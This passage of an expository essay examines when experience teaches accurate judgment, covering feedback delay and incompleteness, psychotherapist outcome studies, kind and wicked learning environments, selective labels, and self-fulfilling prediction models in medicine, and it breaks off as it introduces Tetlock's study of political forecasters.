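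The fact that regularity is relative is less of a problem for Kahneman and Klein's test of intuition, because people can only learn from cues that they can perceive, remember and combine. Suppose a formula predicts loan defaults well from 50 facts about each borrower, each only weakly related to repayment. The outcome is then regular for the formula but still irregular for a loan officer. The formula's success would refute the claim that nobody can predict default, but the officer's instincts about borrowers would deserve no more trust than before.

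Sometimes, however, people can learn a cue that someone else has found, as new neonatal nurses could through their training programme. The training let them use more of the visible signs, though the babies were no more predictable than before.

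## Feedback: how soon, how clear and how complete it must be

A judge can learn from a regular environment only if she finds out how her cases ended. Kahneman and Klein ask for feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal", over a long period of practice. Feedback can come late, leave unclear whether the judgment was right, omit some of the outcomes, or come too few times. Most jobs with poor feedback have several of these problems at once, but any one of them can prevent learning.

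A forester can inspect every one of the thousands of oaks he plants for timber, but good timber takes around a century to grow, so he will die before anyone knows whether he matched the trees to the soil. Shorter delays also make learning harder. By the time an outcome arrives, the judge may have forgotten what she noticed about the case, and other events may have affected the outcome. She also gets fewer chances to adjust her method. A weather forecaster can do so after each day's result, hundreds of times a year, while someone whose results take ten years can do so three or four times in a career, however many cases she judges.

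Prompt feedback can still be unclear. A doctor who prescribes antibiotics for every sore throat and telephones each patient a week later will find that nearly all of them are better. Even after hundreds of patients, she can learn almost nothing from their recoveries about whether the antibiotics helped, because most sore throats clear up by themselves.

Larrick and Feiler use a shop to illustrate incomplete feedback. A manager who has stock left at the end of the month knows exactly how much his customers wanted. If he sells out, he knows only that they wanted at least as much as he stocked. Suppose customers want 60, 80, 100, 120 and 140 coats in five successive months, an average of 100, and he stocks 100 each time. He sells 60, 80, 100, 100 and 100, an average of 88. If he mistakes average sales for average demand and stocks 88, he will sell an average of about 81 in five similar months.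 Feiler, Tong and Larrick found that people underestimate demand in this way even when they know the principles of supply management and have an incentive to be accurate. Feedback is even less complete for a manager who hires staff, because she never learns how the applicants she rejected would have done.

A pilot whose engine fails just after take-off finds out within minutes whether he handled it well, and the result is hard to misread. But engines fail so rarely that hardly any airline pilot could become good at handling this through experience in the air. Larrick and Feiler use a video game as their model of an ideal learning environment because it has obvious cues, instant results and hundreds of attempts. Failure does no harm, so players experiment. Outside games, people often get only one try at a big decision. They also tend to stop trying other ways of doing something once they have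 found an acceptable one. For example, a commuter who always takes the same road home never learns how long the other roads take.

### Weather forecasters and physicians

Weather forecasters have all the advantages of the video game except the freedom to fail. They estimate the chance of rain over the next 24 hours from air pressure, wind, conditions elsewhere, historical patterns and models. Within a day they know whether it rained, by the same definition every time, and they repeat this for years. Larrick and Feiler think this is one reason the forecasters in Murphy and Winkler's study were almost perfectly calibrated. Experienced bridge players and people who bet on horses also learn their results quickly, and they too are close to perfectly calibrated.

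Christensen-Szalanski and Bushyhead's *Physicians' Use of Probabilistic Information in a Real Clinical Setting* (1981, reprinted in 2009) examined how physicians at an outpatient clinic assessed patients with possible pneumonia. The physicians overestimated the probability that their patients had it. But they were sensitive to differences in how much the presence or absence of each symptom revealed, and they appeared to use the base rate correctly. They seem to have known which patients were more likely to be ill (discrimination), even though the probabilities they gave were too high (poor calibration).

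Feedback may not explain all of the difference between forecasters and physicians, because their jobs differ in other ways. Forecasters are employed to give probabilities and have had years of practice in stating them, whereas physicians decide on treatment and may never put a number on a suspicion unless a researcher asks for one. Missing a case of pneumonia is also worse than ordering an unnecessary X-ray, and worry about missing one may raise a physician's estimate. Pneumonia is probably much rarer among patients with a cough than rainy days are among all days, which leaves more room to overestimate it.

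Physicians may not learn from their patients' results that their probability estimates are too high. In *Two Studies of Good Clinical Judgment*, Christensen-Szalanski reports that physicians ordered more X-rays for patients to whom they gave a higher probability of pneumonia. Most seemed to have a threshold above which they acted as though the patient had the disease, but the threshold varied a great deal between physicians. Suppose one physician says 60% when the true chance is 20%, and acts on anything above 50%. Another says 20% for the same patient and acts on anything above 15%. They could treat the same people and see the same recoveries, so the first physician would not learn from her work that her estimates were too high.

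Larrick and Feiler cite work by Armor and Sackett showing that people overrate their own performance in the absence of feedback, but do so less when they merely expect immediate and accurate feedback. Some of the forecasters' calibration could therefore come from knowing that their forecasts would be checked every day, rather than from what they learned by comparing those forecasts with the weather. A comparison of two professions cannot separate these explanations.

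### Do psychotherapists improve with experience?

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by following the same professionals for years. Psychotherapists are the best-studied case. Shanteau listed clinical psychologists among the poor performers, and Tracey, Wampold and colleagues (2014), in *Expertise in Psychotherapy*, reviewed the evidence and found it reasonable to call psychotherapy a profession without expertise. One reason is that practitioners lack tangible feedback, according to the University of Kansas' *Professor authors study examining idea that psychotherapy is a field without expertise* (2014). If that is the main obstacle, therapists who regularly see how their patients are doing should get better at their work.

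Simon Goldberg (not the Goldberg who built formulas from psychologists' ratings), Rousmaniere and colleagues tested this at the counselling centre of a large American university in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016). Before every session, patients answered 45 questions about their distress, their relationships and their work or studies, and the therapists could see the scores immediately. The records covered 170 therapists and 6,591 patients over some 18 years, averaging almost five years per therapist. Staff assigned patients mainly by which therapist had a free appointment, so the experienced therapists did not systematically get the hardest cases.

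On average, patients improved by 0.94 standard deviations, about as much as patients do in clinical trials. But with each additional year of a therapist's experience, the average improvement shrank by 0.012 standard deviations, or roughly one fewer success for every 148 patients. The decline persisted when Goldberg and colleagues adjusted for how ill the patients were at the start, the length of treatment, and the therapists' age, earlier training and caseload. The therapists did become slightly better at keeping patients beyond the second session. In a separate survey of more than 4,000 therapists, most felt they had developed over their careers.

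Goldberg and colleagues also fitted a line to each therapist's results and found that 67 of the 170 lines, or 39%, sloped upwards. Half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer, and about half the lines would have sloped upwards by chance even if no therapist had changed, so the count does not show that 67 therapists improved. A statistical test suggested that some therapists changed differently from others, but those differences explained almost none of the variation in patients' outcomes.

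The therapists got quick, frequent feedback, which in theory should have helped them, but it was probably unclear. A student's score may improve because of something the therapist said or because the exams are over, and the therapist never sees how the same student would have responded to another approach. The therapists were also free to use or ignore the scores. Because every therapist at the centre had access to the scores, the study cannot show what difference they made. But it is strong evidence that years of practice with regular scores are not enough to produce large gains.

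Later studies mostly agree. In 2022, a German team repeated the analysis of Goldberg and colleagues and largely found no association between experience and outcome. *A secondary analysis investigating therapist-effects in a guided internet-based intervention* (Heinrich, Zagorscak and colleagues, 2026) studied 71 therapists who sent written comments to people working through an online programme for depression. The number of clients a therapist had already treated made no detectable difference to the results. However, the programme was highly standardised, and the therapists differed so little from one another that an effect of skill would have been hard to detect.

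In another study from 2016, however, 153 therapists at a mental health agency with a clearer system of feedback appeared to improve with experience. The psychologist Daryl Chow describes a 2026 study by Zumbul and Kivlighan of 45 trainees whose supervisors met them every week and reviewed recordings of their sessions. As the trainees gained hours of practice, their clients' distress fell by a small to moderate amount. But the benefit was no stronger for clients whom a trainee took on later, and Chow concludes that the trainees got better at helping the client in front of them without becoming better therapists in general.

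That conclusion may be too firm. The trainees saw only four or five clients each, so a benefit to later clients would have been hard to detect. The main result is uncertain too. Therapy lasted about 60 sessions on average, and a trainee's hours rise as therapy goes on, so some of the link may come from clients recovering in the ordinary way. The study also had no comparison group without the intensive supervision.

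### What happens when researchers change the feedback

*The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance* (Kluger and DeNisi, 1996) combined about 600 comparisons in which researchers gave feedback to some people and withheld it from others. Feedback improved performance on average, but lowered it in more than a third of the comparisons. Kluger and DeNisi proposed that feedback works less well when it draws people's attention away from the task and towards themselves. The comparisons are good evidence that feedback can help or harm, but weaker evidence for this explanation, because the studies in which feedback did harm differed from the others in many other ways.

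Randomised trials have also tested the kind of scores that the university therapists received. Carney, Rousmaniere and colleagues report that using such feedback from clients can lead to better results. This is compatible with the finding that therapists don't improve over the years. A score can show a therapist that a patient is getting worse, which therapists often fail to notice, so that she can adjust that patient's treatment. Similarly, a driver with a speedometer can keep to the limit for decades without learning to judge her speed unaided. A trial that compares patients treated with and without the scores measures this immediate help. To measure learning, researchers would have to take the scores away afterwards, or look at how the therapists do with new patients.

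Even accurate feedback about outcomes may teach people little when the environment is uncertain. In three experiments published in 2005, Sieck and Arkes asked people to use five cues to decide whether a prospective juror favoured physician-assisted suicide. The participants could consult a statistical equation that classified 77% of the jurors correctly. They seldom looked at it, were less accurate than it was, and were highly overconfident. Telling them the outcomes did not reduce their overconfidence, and neither did calibration feedback, which compares people's confidence with how often they are right. In the third experiment, an enhanced form of calibration feedback did reduce their overconfidence, and they then relied more on the equation and made better judgments.

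Outcomes alone can mislead. A person who always follows a rule that is right 77% of the time will still be told she was wrong in 23 cases out of 100. If she responds to each failure by trying something else, she will do worse. Suppose she follows the rule in a random 77% of cases and does the opposite in the rest. She will be correct in 0.77 × 0.77 + 0.23 × 0.23 of the cases, or about 65%. An explanation of the task (which cues matter, how much, and how often even the best rule fails) would help her more than another hundred outcomes.

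When an outcome follows a series of decisions, the judge also has to work out which of them caused it. Researchers who train AI systems by reward call this the credit assignment problem. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied it with a naval battle game in which two AI advisers helped a human player command. One recommended how many aircraft to use in defence and the other how many in attack. The player made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes and saw the final score at the end. Parakh and Feigh analysed 26 players, who played six games each.

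The timing of the defence affected the score most, and players did best when they sent out defensive aircraft late and gradually. The defence adviser tended to recommend sending them immediately and together. But after a bad game, many players left their defence unchanged and attacked later, against the attack adviser's advice. Parakh and Feigh conclude that the players blamed the wrong adviser.

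The experiment is weak evidence that delay was responsible, because every player had the same delay. It needed a comparison group that learned the effect of each decision at once. The delay was also only partial, since a running score was on the screen throughout. Parakh and Feigh inferred blame from the players' moves and did not analyse the questionnaires in which players said whether each adviser had been wrong. A player who holds back her attack after a heavy loss may have become cautious without blaming anyone.

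### Learning from other people's cases

Doctors don't have to learn medicine from their own patients alone, because medical students study treatments that researchers have tested on thousands of people before they begin to see patients. Larrick and Feiler argue that an account of expertise based only on individuals underestimates what people can learn. In their simplest example, trial and error is a terrible way for one person to find out which mushrooms are poisonous, but a society can learn it from the people who died and pass the knowledge on. The forester can also plant oaks sensibly if his predecessors kept records.

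This is a serious objection to any test based only on a professional's personal feedback. The university therapists did not improve with practice, but their patients still recovered about as well as patients in clinical trials. The therapists could have learned effective methods in training and kept using them. Likewise, the physicians at the outpatient clinic may have learned from medical teaching which symptoms point to pneumonia. That teaching would have been less help with the probabilities they gave, because a physician can't learn from a textbook that her own estimates run high.

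Pooled knowledge is unreliable when the feedback behind it is poor. For centuries, each generation of doctors taught the next to use bloodletting, though it harmed their patients. More recently, much of the financial industry relied on a formula, the Gaussian copula, to estimate how closely the risks of different investments were connected. The formula was elegant and easy to use, but it did not account for how failing mortgages could lower the value of a whole part of the housing market. A profession can avoid such mistakes if some of its members keep testing what the others take for granted, preferably with controlled experiments. An experiment solves the problem of the sore throats because the patients who don't get the antibiotic show what would have happened without it.

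People can also know research findings without being able to use them. A student may have memorised the signs of an infection and still fail to recognise them in a particular baby. Larrick and Feiler point to hospital rounds, where students practise on real patients and a senior physician corrects them on the spot. The students get feedback without waiting for the patient's outcome, but what they learn depends on the senior physician being right. Experts can also find it hard to explain what they do, as the neonatal nurses did before researchers interviewed them about particular incidents.

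So a professional's skill can depend on feedback that she never received. Someone must have had good feedback on cases like hers, and she must have practiced enough, with correction, to apply what they learned.

### Simulators and deliberate practice

A simulator can provide the repetitions that a job lacks. Pilots can practise engine failures as often as they like without endangering anyone, and can try different responses to the same emergency, which real life never allows. Old cases can serve the same purpose if somebody has recorded how they ended. Kahneman thought that radiologists learn of their mistakes too slowly and unreliably, but a trainee could work through a hundred old scans with confirmed diagnoses in a day or two and see each answer immediately. Kahneman and Klein mention that experienced fire commanders do something similar less formally, by imagining and talking over many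 fires in addition to those they have fought.

Simulated practice teaches people about the real task only if somebody already knows how the real situation behaves. Engineers can build a flight simulator because they understand how an aircraft behaves when an engine stops. Nobody has comparable knowledge of how a particular patient will respond to a remark in therapy, so a trainee who practises on an actor may learn what the scriptwriter believes about patients. Similarly, a simulator of long-range political events would give quick, clear and plentiful feedback, but players could become very good at predicting its results without getting better at predicting real events.

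People stop improving when their work no longer stretches them, so someone with thousands of hours of city driving is not ready for a motor race. The psychologist Anders Ericsson used the term "deliberate practice" for conscious work on a specific task that is unfamiliar but relevant to future challenges. *Does Practice Make Perfect?*, which reports a small randomised trial of a practice course for therapists, lists four elements of deliberate practice in psychotherapy: a sustained and systematic effort to improve, guidance from a teacher, immediate and continuing feedback, and repeated practice alone, outside sessions with patients.

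Deliberate practice has worked in music and athletics, but there is little evidence that it works in psychotherapy. In *The role of deliberate practice in the development of highly effective psychotherapists*, Chow, Miller and colleagues (2015) found that therapists who spent more time trying to improve their skills had better results with clients. That analysis covered only 17 therapists, and better therapists may enjoy practising more. When another team repeated the study in 2022, the total time that therapists said they spent on learning did not predict their clients' outcomes. Ordinary supervision does not seem to improve outcomes either. Miller, Hubble and Chow (2018) cite a study of 23 supervisors, 175 therapists and 6,521 clients in which supervision did not significantly affect how the clients fared. Neither the 2022 study nor the supervision study tested deliberate practice in the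 full sense, since hours spent on learning need not include a teacher or immediate feedback, and a supervisor who hears only the therapist's account of a session may have little to correct.

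## Wicked environments: when experience teaches the wrong lesson

Early in the 20th century, a physician at a New York hospital was known for recognising typhoid fever in its earliest stages. He believed that the tongue showed signs of the disease, so he felt patients' tongues with his fingers before making his predictions. He was always right, but he did not wash his hands between patients and was giving them typhoid. The medical writer Lewis Thomas, who published the story in 1983, thought him a more effective carrier than Typhoid Mary, a cook who had infected several New York households.

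The physician saw plenty of clear outcomes. Each new case of typhoid could only make him more confident in his method, whether or not a patient's tongue revealed anything. The anecdote was told long afterwards, and it is hard to believe that every patient fell ill, so it works better as an illustration than as evidence.

Hogarth introduced the idea of a wicked learning environment in 2001. *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments* (Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer, 2015) restates his original definition, which depended only on the quality of the feedback. Under that definition, feedback in a kind environment links outcomes directly to the appropriate judgments or actions. In *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition* (2002), Hogarth added that kind feedback must be timely.

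Kahneman and Klein adopted the term "wicked" for environments where the regularities people can observe are misleading, and distinguished them from environments that are merely unpredictable. If typhoid had struck the ward at random, the physician would often have been wrong and might have come to doubt himself.

### Learning in one setting and judging in another

The 2015 account explains what makes feedback misleading, which the 2001 definition does not. It compares the learning setting, which contains the cases a person learns from, with the target setting, which contains the cases to which she applies the lessons. Hogarth and colleagues describe six ways the two can match or fail to match, and illustrate them with a manager who uses a test to choose job candidates.

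In case A, the settings match perfectly, and the test score predicts job performance exactly. In case B, they match apart from random error, so high scorers usually do better on the job. Both cases are kind, and the other four are wicked.

In case C, the manager learns from only part of the range he has to judge. He hires nobody who scores below 10, so he never finds out how low scorers would have done. In case D, he learned from a wider range of people than he now faces. The local university has lowered its admission standards and the strongest candidates no longer apply, but he hasn't noticed. In case E, the settings overlap, but something systematic has changed the cases he learned from. For example, the people he hires get excellent mentors, so they perform better than they otherwise would. In case F, the settings have nothing in common. The manager judges candidates by their physical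 appearance, which is unrelated to how well they work.

Some of these mismatches do more damage than others. In case D, the manager will expect better recruits than he gets, but his prediction for each applicant will be sound if a score of 15 still means what it used to. Case F fits the scheme least well, because if the manager could see how every applicant turned out, he would have the evidence that looks do not matter, and any mistake would be his own. The environment would mislead him only if, say, good-looking recruits got better mentors.

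The typhoid physician is an example of case E because his touch changed the patients from whom he learned. Hogarth and colleagues say that a changing world usually produces the same kind of mismatch, unless people can learn the pattern of change from experience, as they can with the seasons.

### Why noise alone does not make an environment wicked

Suppose in some town it rains on 55% of days that start cloudy and 45% of days that start clear. A forecaster who predicts rain after a cloudy morning and a dry day after a clear one will be right 55% of the time. Her environment is kind but very noisy. After a few years she will know both percentages almost exactly, and therefore how little the morning sky helps her predict rain.

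Now suppose that half of a manager's applicants score high on a test and half score low, and that 90% of the high scorers and 40% of the low scorers would succeed in the job. The manager has never hired a low scorer and believes that only 10% of them would succeed. If he predicts that every high scorer will succeed and every low scorer will fail, he will be correct for 90% of the first group and 60% of the second, or 75% overall. He predicts better than the forecaster, although his environment is wicked and hers is kind. But four in every ten low scorers he turns away would have been good workers, and he can't learn this from experience because he never hires any low scorers.

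More experience helps the forecaster because random errors tend to cancel out in a large sample. But the manager, who hires only high scorers, could hire another thousand of them without learning anything about how low scorers would have performed.

Stock picking is therefore kind in its feedback, although people often call it wicked. A trader who bets on tomorrow's prices gets prompt, exact results from the same market he will trade in the next day. But that market lacks the regularity he would need to learn to predict prices. This is why Hogarth and colleagues call a kind environment necessary for accurate intuition but don't call it sufficient.

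### A worthless test with an excellent record

The hiring example becomes more troubling when missing cases and special treatment occur together. Suppose 1,000 people apply to a firm, and 60% of them would succeed if hired without special help. The manager gives them all a test with no predictive value and hires the 200 with the highest scores. The firm then gives each recruit a good mentor, which raises their success rate to 80%.

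| | With mentoring | Without mentoring |
|---|---|---|
| The 200 highest scorers | 160 succeed (80%) | 120 would succeed (60%) |
| The other 800 applicants | 640 would succeed (80%) | 480 would succeed (60%) |

The manager sees only the top left cell, 160 successes and 40 failures, and concludes that the test is a good way to find people who can do the job. If he has heard that about 60% of people like his applicants succeed in such work, he may calculate that the test has raised the success rate by 20 percentage points. In fact the mentors produced the whole improvement, and the firm would have had the same success rate if it had chosen applicants by lottery.

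To discover this, he would have to hire some low scorers and give them the same mentoring as the high scorers. If he hired 100 of each, about 80 in each group would succeed. If he hired a few low scorers as an experiment but gave them no mentors, only 60% would succeed, and he would wrongly conclude that the test worked.

He already has one clue, which is whether the higher scorers among his 200 recruits did better than the lower scorers. If the test were worthless, they would not have. But a weak result is hard to interpret, because even a useful test predicts performance less well among people who all scored high on it. If scores and performance follow bell curves, a test that correlates 0.50 with performance across all the applicants would correlate only about 0.26 among the top fifth. With 200 recruits he could probably distinguish that from zero, but with 20 he could not.

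Einhorn and Hogarth (1981), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, summarise a formal model of this problem that they had published three years earlier. The model combined the quality of a person's judgment with the base rate, the proportion of candidates selected and the effect of the treatment they receive. In a wide range of conditions, people could learn to be overconfident in poor judgment and stay so. The proportion selected matters because a firm that takes only the top few of many applicants can get impressive results from a weak test, as long as the test has some value. The model shows that experience could have this effect, but not how often it does in real firms.

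Einhorn and Hogarth also describe a waiter in a busy restaurant who thinks he can spot the customers who will tip well. He gives them better service, and when they tip well, he takes it as confirmation. He could test his judgment by giving poor service to some customers he expects to tip well and good service to some he expects to tip badly. But if his judgment is sound, the experiment will cost him money. Einhorn and Hogarth doubt that a waiter who understood this would necessarily choose to learn.

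Judgments can be self-fulfilling even without a formal decision. In Hogarth's example, you smile at an acquaintance, the acquaintance smiles back, and you feel that the person likes you. If you hadn't smiled, the acquaintance might not have either, and you might have inferred that the person liked you less. A meteorologist is in a better position because her forecast doesn't affect the weather. Learning Spy's *Is teaching a wicked game* quotes a contrast between meteorologists and physicians, who act on their diagnoses and so change what happens to the patient.

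### Survivors, ceilings and hot stoves

People can also learn from a distorted set of cases without changing any of them. Survivorship bias occurs when failures disappear from view. Failed entrepreneurs go out of business, so anyone who judges by existing companies will overestimate a new one's chances. Mutual fund companies drop funds that perform badly. Suppose a company runs ten funds of equal size, and five return 8% a year while the other five return 2%. If it closes the worse five, it can truthfully advertise that its funds have returned 8% a year, although its investors earned 5% on average.

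Censoring means that observations stop at some limit, as they did for the shop manager who sold out of coats. Hogarth and colleagues give the example of a manager who notices when an employee fails to finish a task, but seldom learns how much more an employee who does finish could have done. A clerk who always finishes her 20 files a day might be able to finish 22 or 40.

Researchers who train prediction models call missing outcomes of this kind "selective labels", because a human decision determines which cases get an outcome, or label. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) uses the example of bail. Courts want to predict which defendants would fail to appear for trial, but they can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have appeared if released. Suppose a judge releases 700 of 1,000 defendants and 70 of them do not appear. The failure rate among those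 released is 10%. If she had released everyone, the rate could have been anywhere from 7% to 37%, depending on how many of the 300 she detained would have failed to appear.

A model trained on such records learns about the people the judge thought safe to release, as *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) explains, and its predictions may be wrong for everyone else. Doctors order a definitive test for only some patients, so the accuracy of a diagnosis is known only for them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces the study of this problem, called verification bias, to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes.

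The hot-stove effect is named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on one again, not even a cold one. Suppose a woman moves to a city with 100 restaurants, each of which serves a good meal 70% of the time. She tries each restaurant once. After a good meal she keeps going back until she knows the place well, and after a bad one she never returns. She will end up with a correct opinion of about 70 restaurants and will go on believing that the other 30 never serve a good meal. Her estimates for all 100 restaurants will average about 49%, which is too low because she went back only to the restaurants she had overestimated.

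Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that this pattern creates a bias against risky and unfamiliar options, so people and organisations can seem to dislike risk when they have only repeated what worked. Slower or less precise learning reduces the bias. A diner who forgets her bad meal may give the restaurant another chance, though she will also take longer to give up on restaurants that are bad. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that the bias remains when people still sometimes choose an option that seems worse, but less often. Most learners underestimate an option's value even if they update their beliefs by the rules of probability.

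These results are mathematical, and real people may have other reasons for ignoring an option that has improved. In *Patterns of choice adaptation in dynamic risky environments* (2022), participants made repeated choices while the options changed. Some saw only the results of the options they chose. In the second period of the task, they made the better choice 67% of the time after a change for the worse but only 44% after a change for the better. Others also saw what the rejected option would have paid, and they made the better choice 64% and 52% of the time, respectively. The gap fell from 23 percentage points to 12, so missing information seems to explain about half of it, but people were also slow to respond to improvements they could see.

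Hogarth and colleagues think that people who know about missing cases still usually assume the two settings match, partly because that is simple and partly because it is unclear what else to do. The manager who knows that he has never hired a low scorer, for example, still doesn't know how low scorers would have performed.

People can judge more accurately when someone gives them a fair sample. In experiments Hogarth and Soyer published in 2011, participants watched the outcomes of a simulated random process one after another, then gave quite accurate answers to problems that people usually get wrong. This suggests that some errors of judgment come from the cases people have seen rather than from faulty reasoning. But building a simulator requires understanding the process first, and nobody could have built one for the typhoid physician without discovering how he spread the disease.

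### Predictions that change what they predict

Since 2020, computer scientists have studied self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts as "performative prediction", which *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) defines as prediction that can change reality. A forecast of heavy traffic may send drivers onto other roads and so prove false. A bank's forecast that a borrower will default may lead it to charge more interest, which makes default more likely.

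*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo et al., 2020) distinguishes two standards for such forecasts. A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that its own use produces. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a smaller error when each is tested on the data its own use would produce.

A forecast can be accurate partly because it causes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose a bank charges higher interest when it predicts more defaults, so that a group of borrowers has a 10% chance of default plus half of whatever chance the bank predicts. If the bank predicts 10%, then 15% will default. If it raises its forecast to 15%, then 17.5% will default. With further updates, the forecast and the default rate will both settle at 20%. The forecast is then perfectly calibrated and performatively stable, so the bank will find no reason in its records to change it.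 Yet half of those defaults happen only because the bank's forecast raised the interest rate.

If the bank instead predicted that nobody would default, 10% of borrowers would. Statisticians often score forecasts by the average squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, counting a default as 1 and a repayment as 0. The stable forecast has an error of 0.16, and the forecast of no defaults has an error of only 0.10. The forecast of no defaults is badly calibrated, but its error is lower because it makes the borrowers more predictable. Neither calibration nor squared error measures whether the borrowers are better off.

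Later work shows that stability can guarantee very little. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) constructs a case in which the usual methods settle on a stable model with the largest possible error. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to build models that influence outcomes and whose predictions no efficient test can distinguish from the truth, but questions whether such models are valuable.

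Medicine has clear examples of the harm this can do. In *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) prove that a model can stay as good at distinguishing high-risk from low-risk patients, or even get better, after a hospital starts using it, while the patients do worse. In their example, a medical centre wants to give radiotherapy to fewer patients with end-stage cancer because the side effects are unpleasant. It reserves the treatment for those likely to live longest, using a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumour is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumours tend to die sooner, so the centre stops treating them. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so these were the patients the treatment helped.

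Suppose the centre sees 100 patients with each kind of tumour. When everyone got radiotherapy, 60 patients with slow-growing tumours and 40 with fast-growing ones survived for six months. Radiotherapy does nothing for slow-growing tumours, so 60 of those patients still survive under the new policy, but only 20 of the patients with fast-growing tumours do. Researchers often measure discrimination by the AUC, which is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen survivor above a randomly chosen patient who died, with ties counting as half. A model that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. The 20 extra deaths raise the AUC from 0.60 to 0.71, so the model appears to have improved.

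Checking calibration would reveal this problem, because the model predicted 40% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours and only 20% survived. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove more generally that if a model is well calibrated both before and after a hospital uses it to decide on treatment, the hospital either has not changed any treatments or has changed them only where the change makes no difference. A model that stayed perfectly calibrated would therefore have been useless for these decisions.

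Checking calibration reveals the problem only if the centre keeps comparing outcomes with the original forecasts. Many experts recommend updating a model when its performance changes. If the centre retrained its model on the new data, the model would predict 20% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and 20% would survive. The check would no longer show a problem, and the centre would go on withholding a treatment that works.

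A good model can also seem to get worse. Suppose a model divides patients into two equal groups, and that without treatment 30% of the high-risk group and 10% of the low-risk group would have heart attacks. Doctors give the high-risk patients a drug, and their rate falls to 12%. The model's AUC drops from 0.66 to about 0.53. A hospital that looked only at that figure might abandon a model that was helping doctors prevent heart attacks.

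The proofs of these results assume a simple case in which the model uses one feature with two possible values and the hospital previously treated either everyone or no one. The radiotherapy example is hypothetical, though it draws on a 1966 study of how tumours respond. In simulations, van Amsterdam and colleagues found harmful self-fulfilling models without assuming extreme treatment effects, which makes the problem plausible in practice but does not show how common it is. They recommend a trial that gives randomly selected clinicians access to the model, so that researchers can compare their patients' outcomes with those of other clinicians' patients.

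*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes how such a model could also stop a hospital from noticing medical progress. In its hypothetical example, a hospital denies ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body, to anyone with less than a 10% predicted chance of survival. If patients with severe lung failure who have had stem-cell transplants fall below that threshold, they no longer get ECMO and more of them may die. ECMO might later improve enough to save such patients, but the hospital would have no recent cases to learn this from.

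Acting on a prediction can make it impossible to tell whether the prediction was right, even when the outcome would have been the same anyway. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) separates prophecies that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors withdraw treatment from a patient they consider hopeless, the patient will die whether or not the doctors were right. Some of these patients would have died even with treatment, but doctors cannot tell which ones from the deaths alone. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) suggests looking for patients who received treatment despite a poor forecast. Their outcomes would be more informative, although doctors may have continued treatment because they saw some reason for hope.

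### Wicked problems, ill-structured domains and slow feedback

Hogarth's term is easily confused with "wicked problems", which the planning scholars Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber described in 1973. They meant public policy problems, such as urban poverty, that have no agreed definition or solution and no point at which anyone can declare them solved. The physician had an ordinary problem with a definite answer, whether a patient had typhoid, and he went wrong because of how he learned. The two ideas overlap, because Rittel and Webber also held that planners cannot learn by trial and error when every attempt has lasting consequences.

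In an ill-structured domain, cases with the same name differ greatly, as heart attacks do. Commoncog's *Ill-Structured Domains Aren't Necessarily Wicked* argues that whether a domain is ill-structured is separate from whether people learn in a kind environment. It quotes Hogarth's 2001 book, in which he considered emergency-room physicians a classic example of people in a wicked environment. They send patients with minor problems home to their own doctors and patients with serious ones to other wards, so they rarely find out how a case ended. The hospital could make their environment kinder by telling them the outcomes, though the illnesses would be just as varied.

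Commoncog applies the same reasoning to investing, and suggests that keeping a journal of decisions can partly make up for the wickedness of the environment. The argument is weaker there, because a journal can give an investor an accurate record but cannot make stock prices more predictable, so it may mainly help him discover sooner that he has no skill.

Slow or complicated work is not necessarily wicked, although many people use the word that way. The blog post *Kind and Wicked* (2024), for example, associates wicked environments with unclear rules, delayed or uncertain feedback and complex systems involving people. Hogarth's requirement of timely feedback partly supports this usage, but the 2015 account does not mention speed. Delay alone would not mislead the forester who has his predecessors' records, unless, say, the climate had changed since they planted their oaks. Complexity is an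 even poorer guide. Chess is kind despite being very complicated, and the manager with the worthless test was in a wicked environment even though he had only a single score and a yes-or-no decision to make.

This difference affects which remedies work. A diary of decisions helps with slow feedback because it preserves what a person thought at the time. It would not have helped the typhoid physician, who would have recorded one success after another.

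### What a good record can hide

A second firm with the same 1,000 applicants might use a good test and hire 200 people, 160 of whom succeed without any mentoring. Its manager would have the same record as the manager with the worthless test. After ten such years, each would have 1,600 successes from 2,000 recruits and would probably be very confident.

If both firms replaced their tests with a lottery, the firm with the good test would fall to about 120 successes a year, and the other would stay at 160. If the firm with the worthless test cut its mentoring budget instead, it would fall to 120, and its manager might blame that year's applicants. To tell which manager could pick good workers, an outsider would need to know what happened to workers after they were hired and how the rejected applicants would have done under the same conditions. Most firms have no record of how the rejected applicants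 would have done, because they never hired them.

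## Forecasting world politics: a test of the claim that some judgment cannot be skilled

Political forecasters rarely face the hiring manager's problems. An academic who predicts an election seldom affects the result, and the result becomes public whatever she predicted. An outsider with a written record of her predictions can therefore score all of them.

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting such predictions during the Cold War. At 30 he was the youngest member of a committee that discussed Soviet intentions and American policy. According to *The Peculiar Blindness of Experts* (2019), he noticed how many of the renowned experts around him contradicted one another and ignored counterarguments. In a class published by Edge (2015), Tetlock recalled Kahneman telling him over lunch in the late 1980s that the average political expert would struggle to beat an attentive reader of the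 *New York Times* at forecasting.

Over 20 years, Tetlock gathered forecasts from 284 experts, who had worked in their specialities for more than 12 years on average. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005, new edition 2017).

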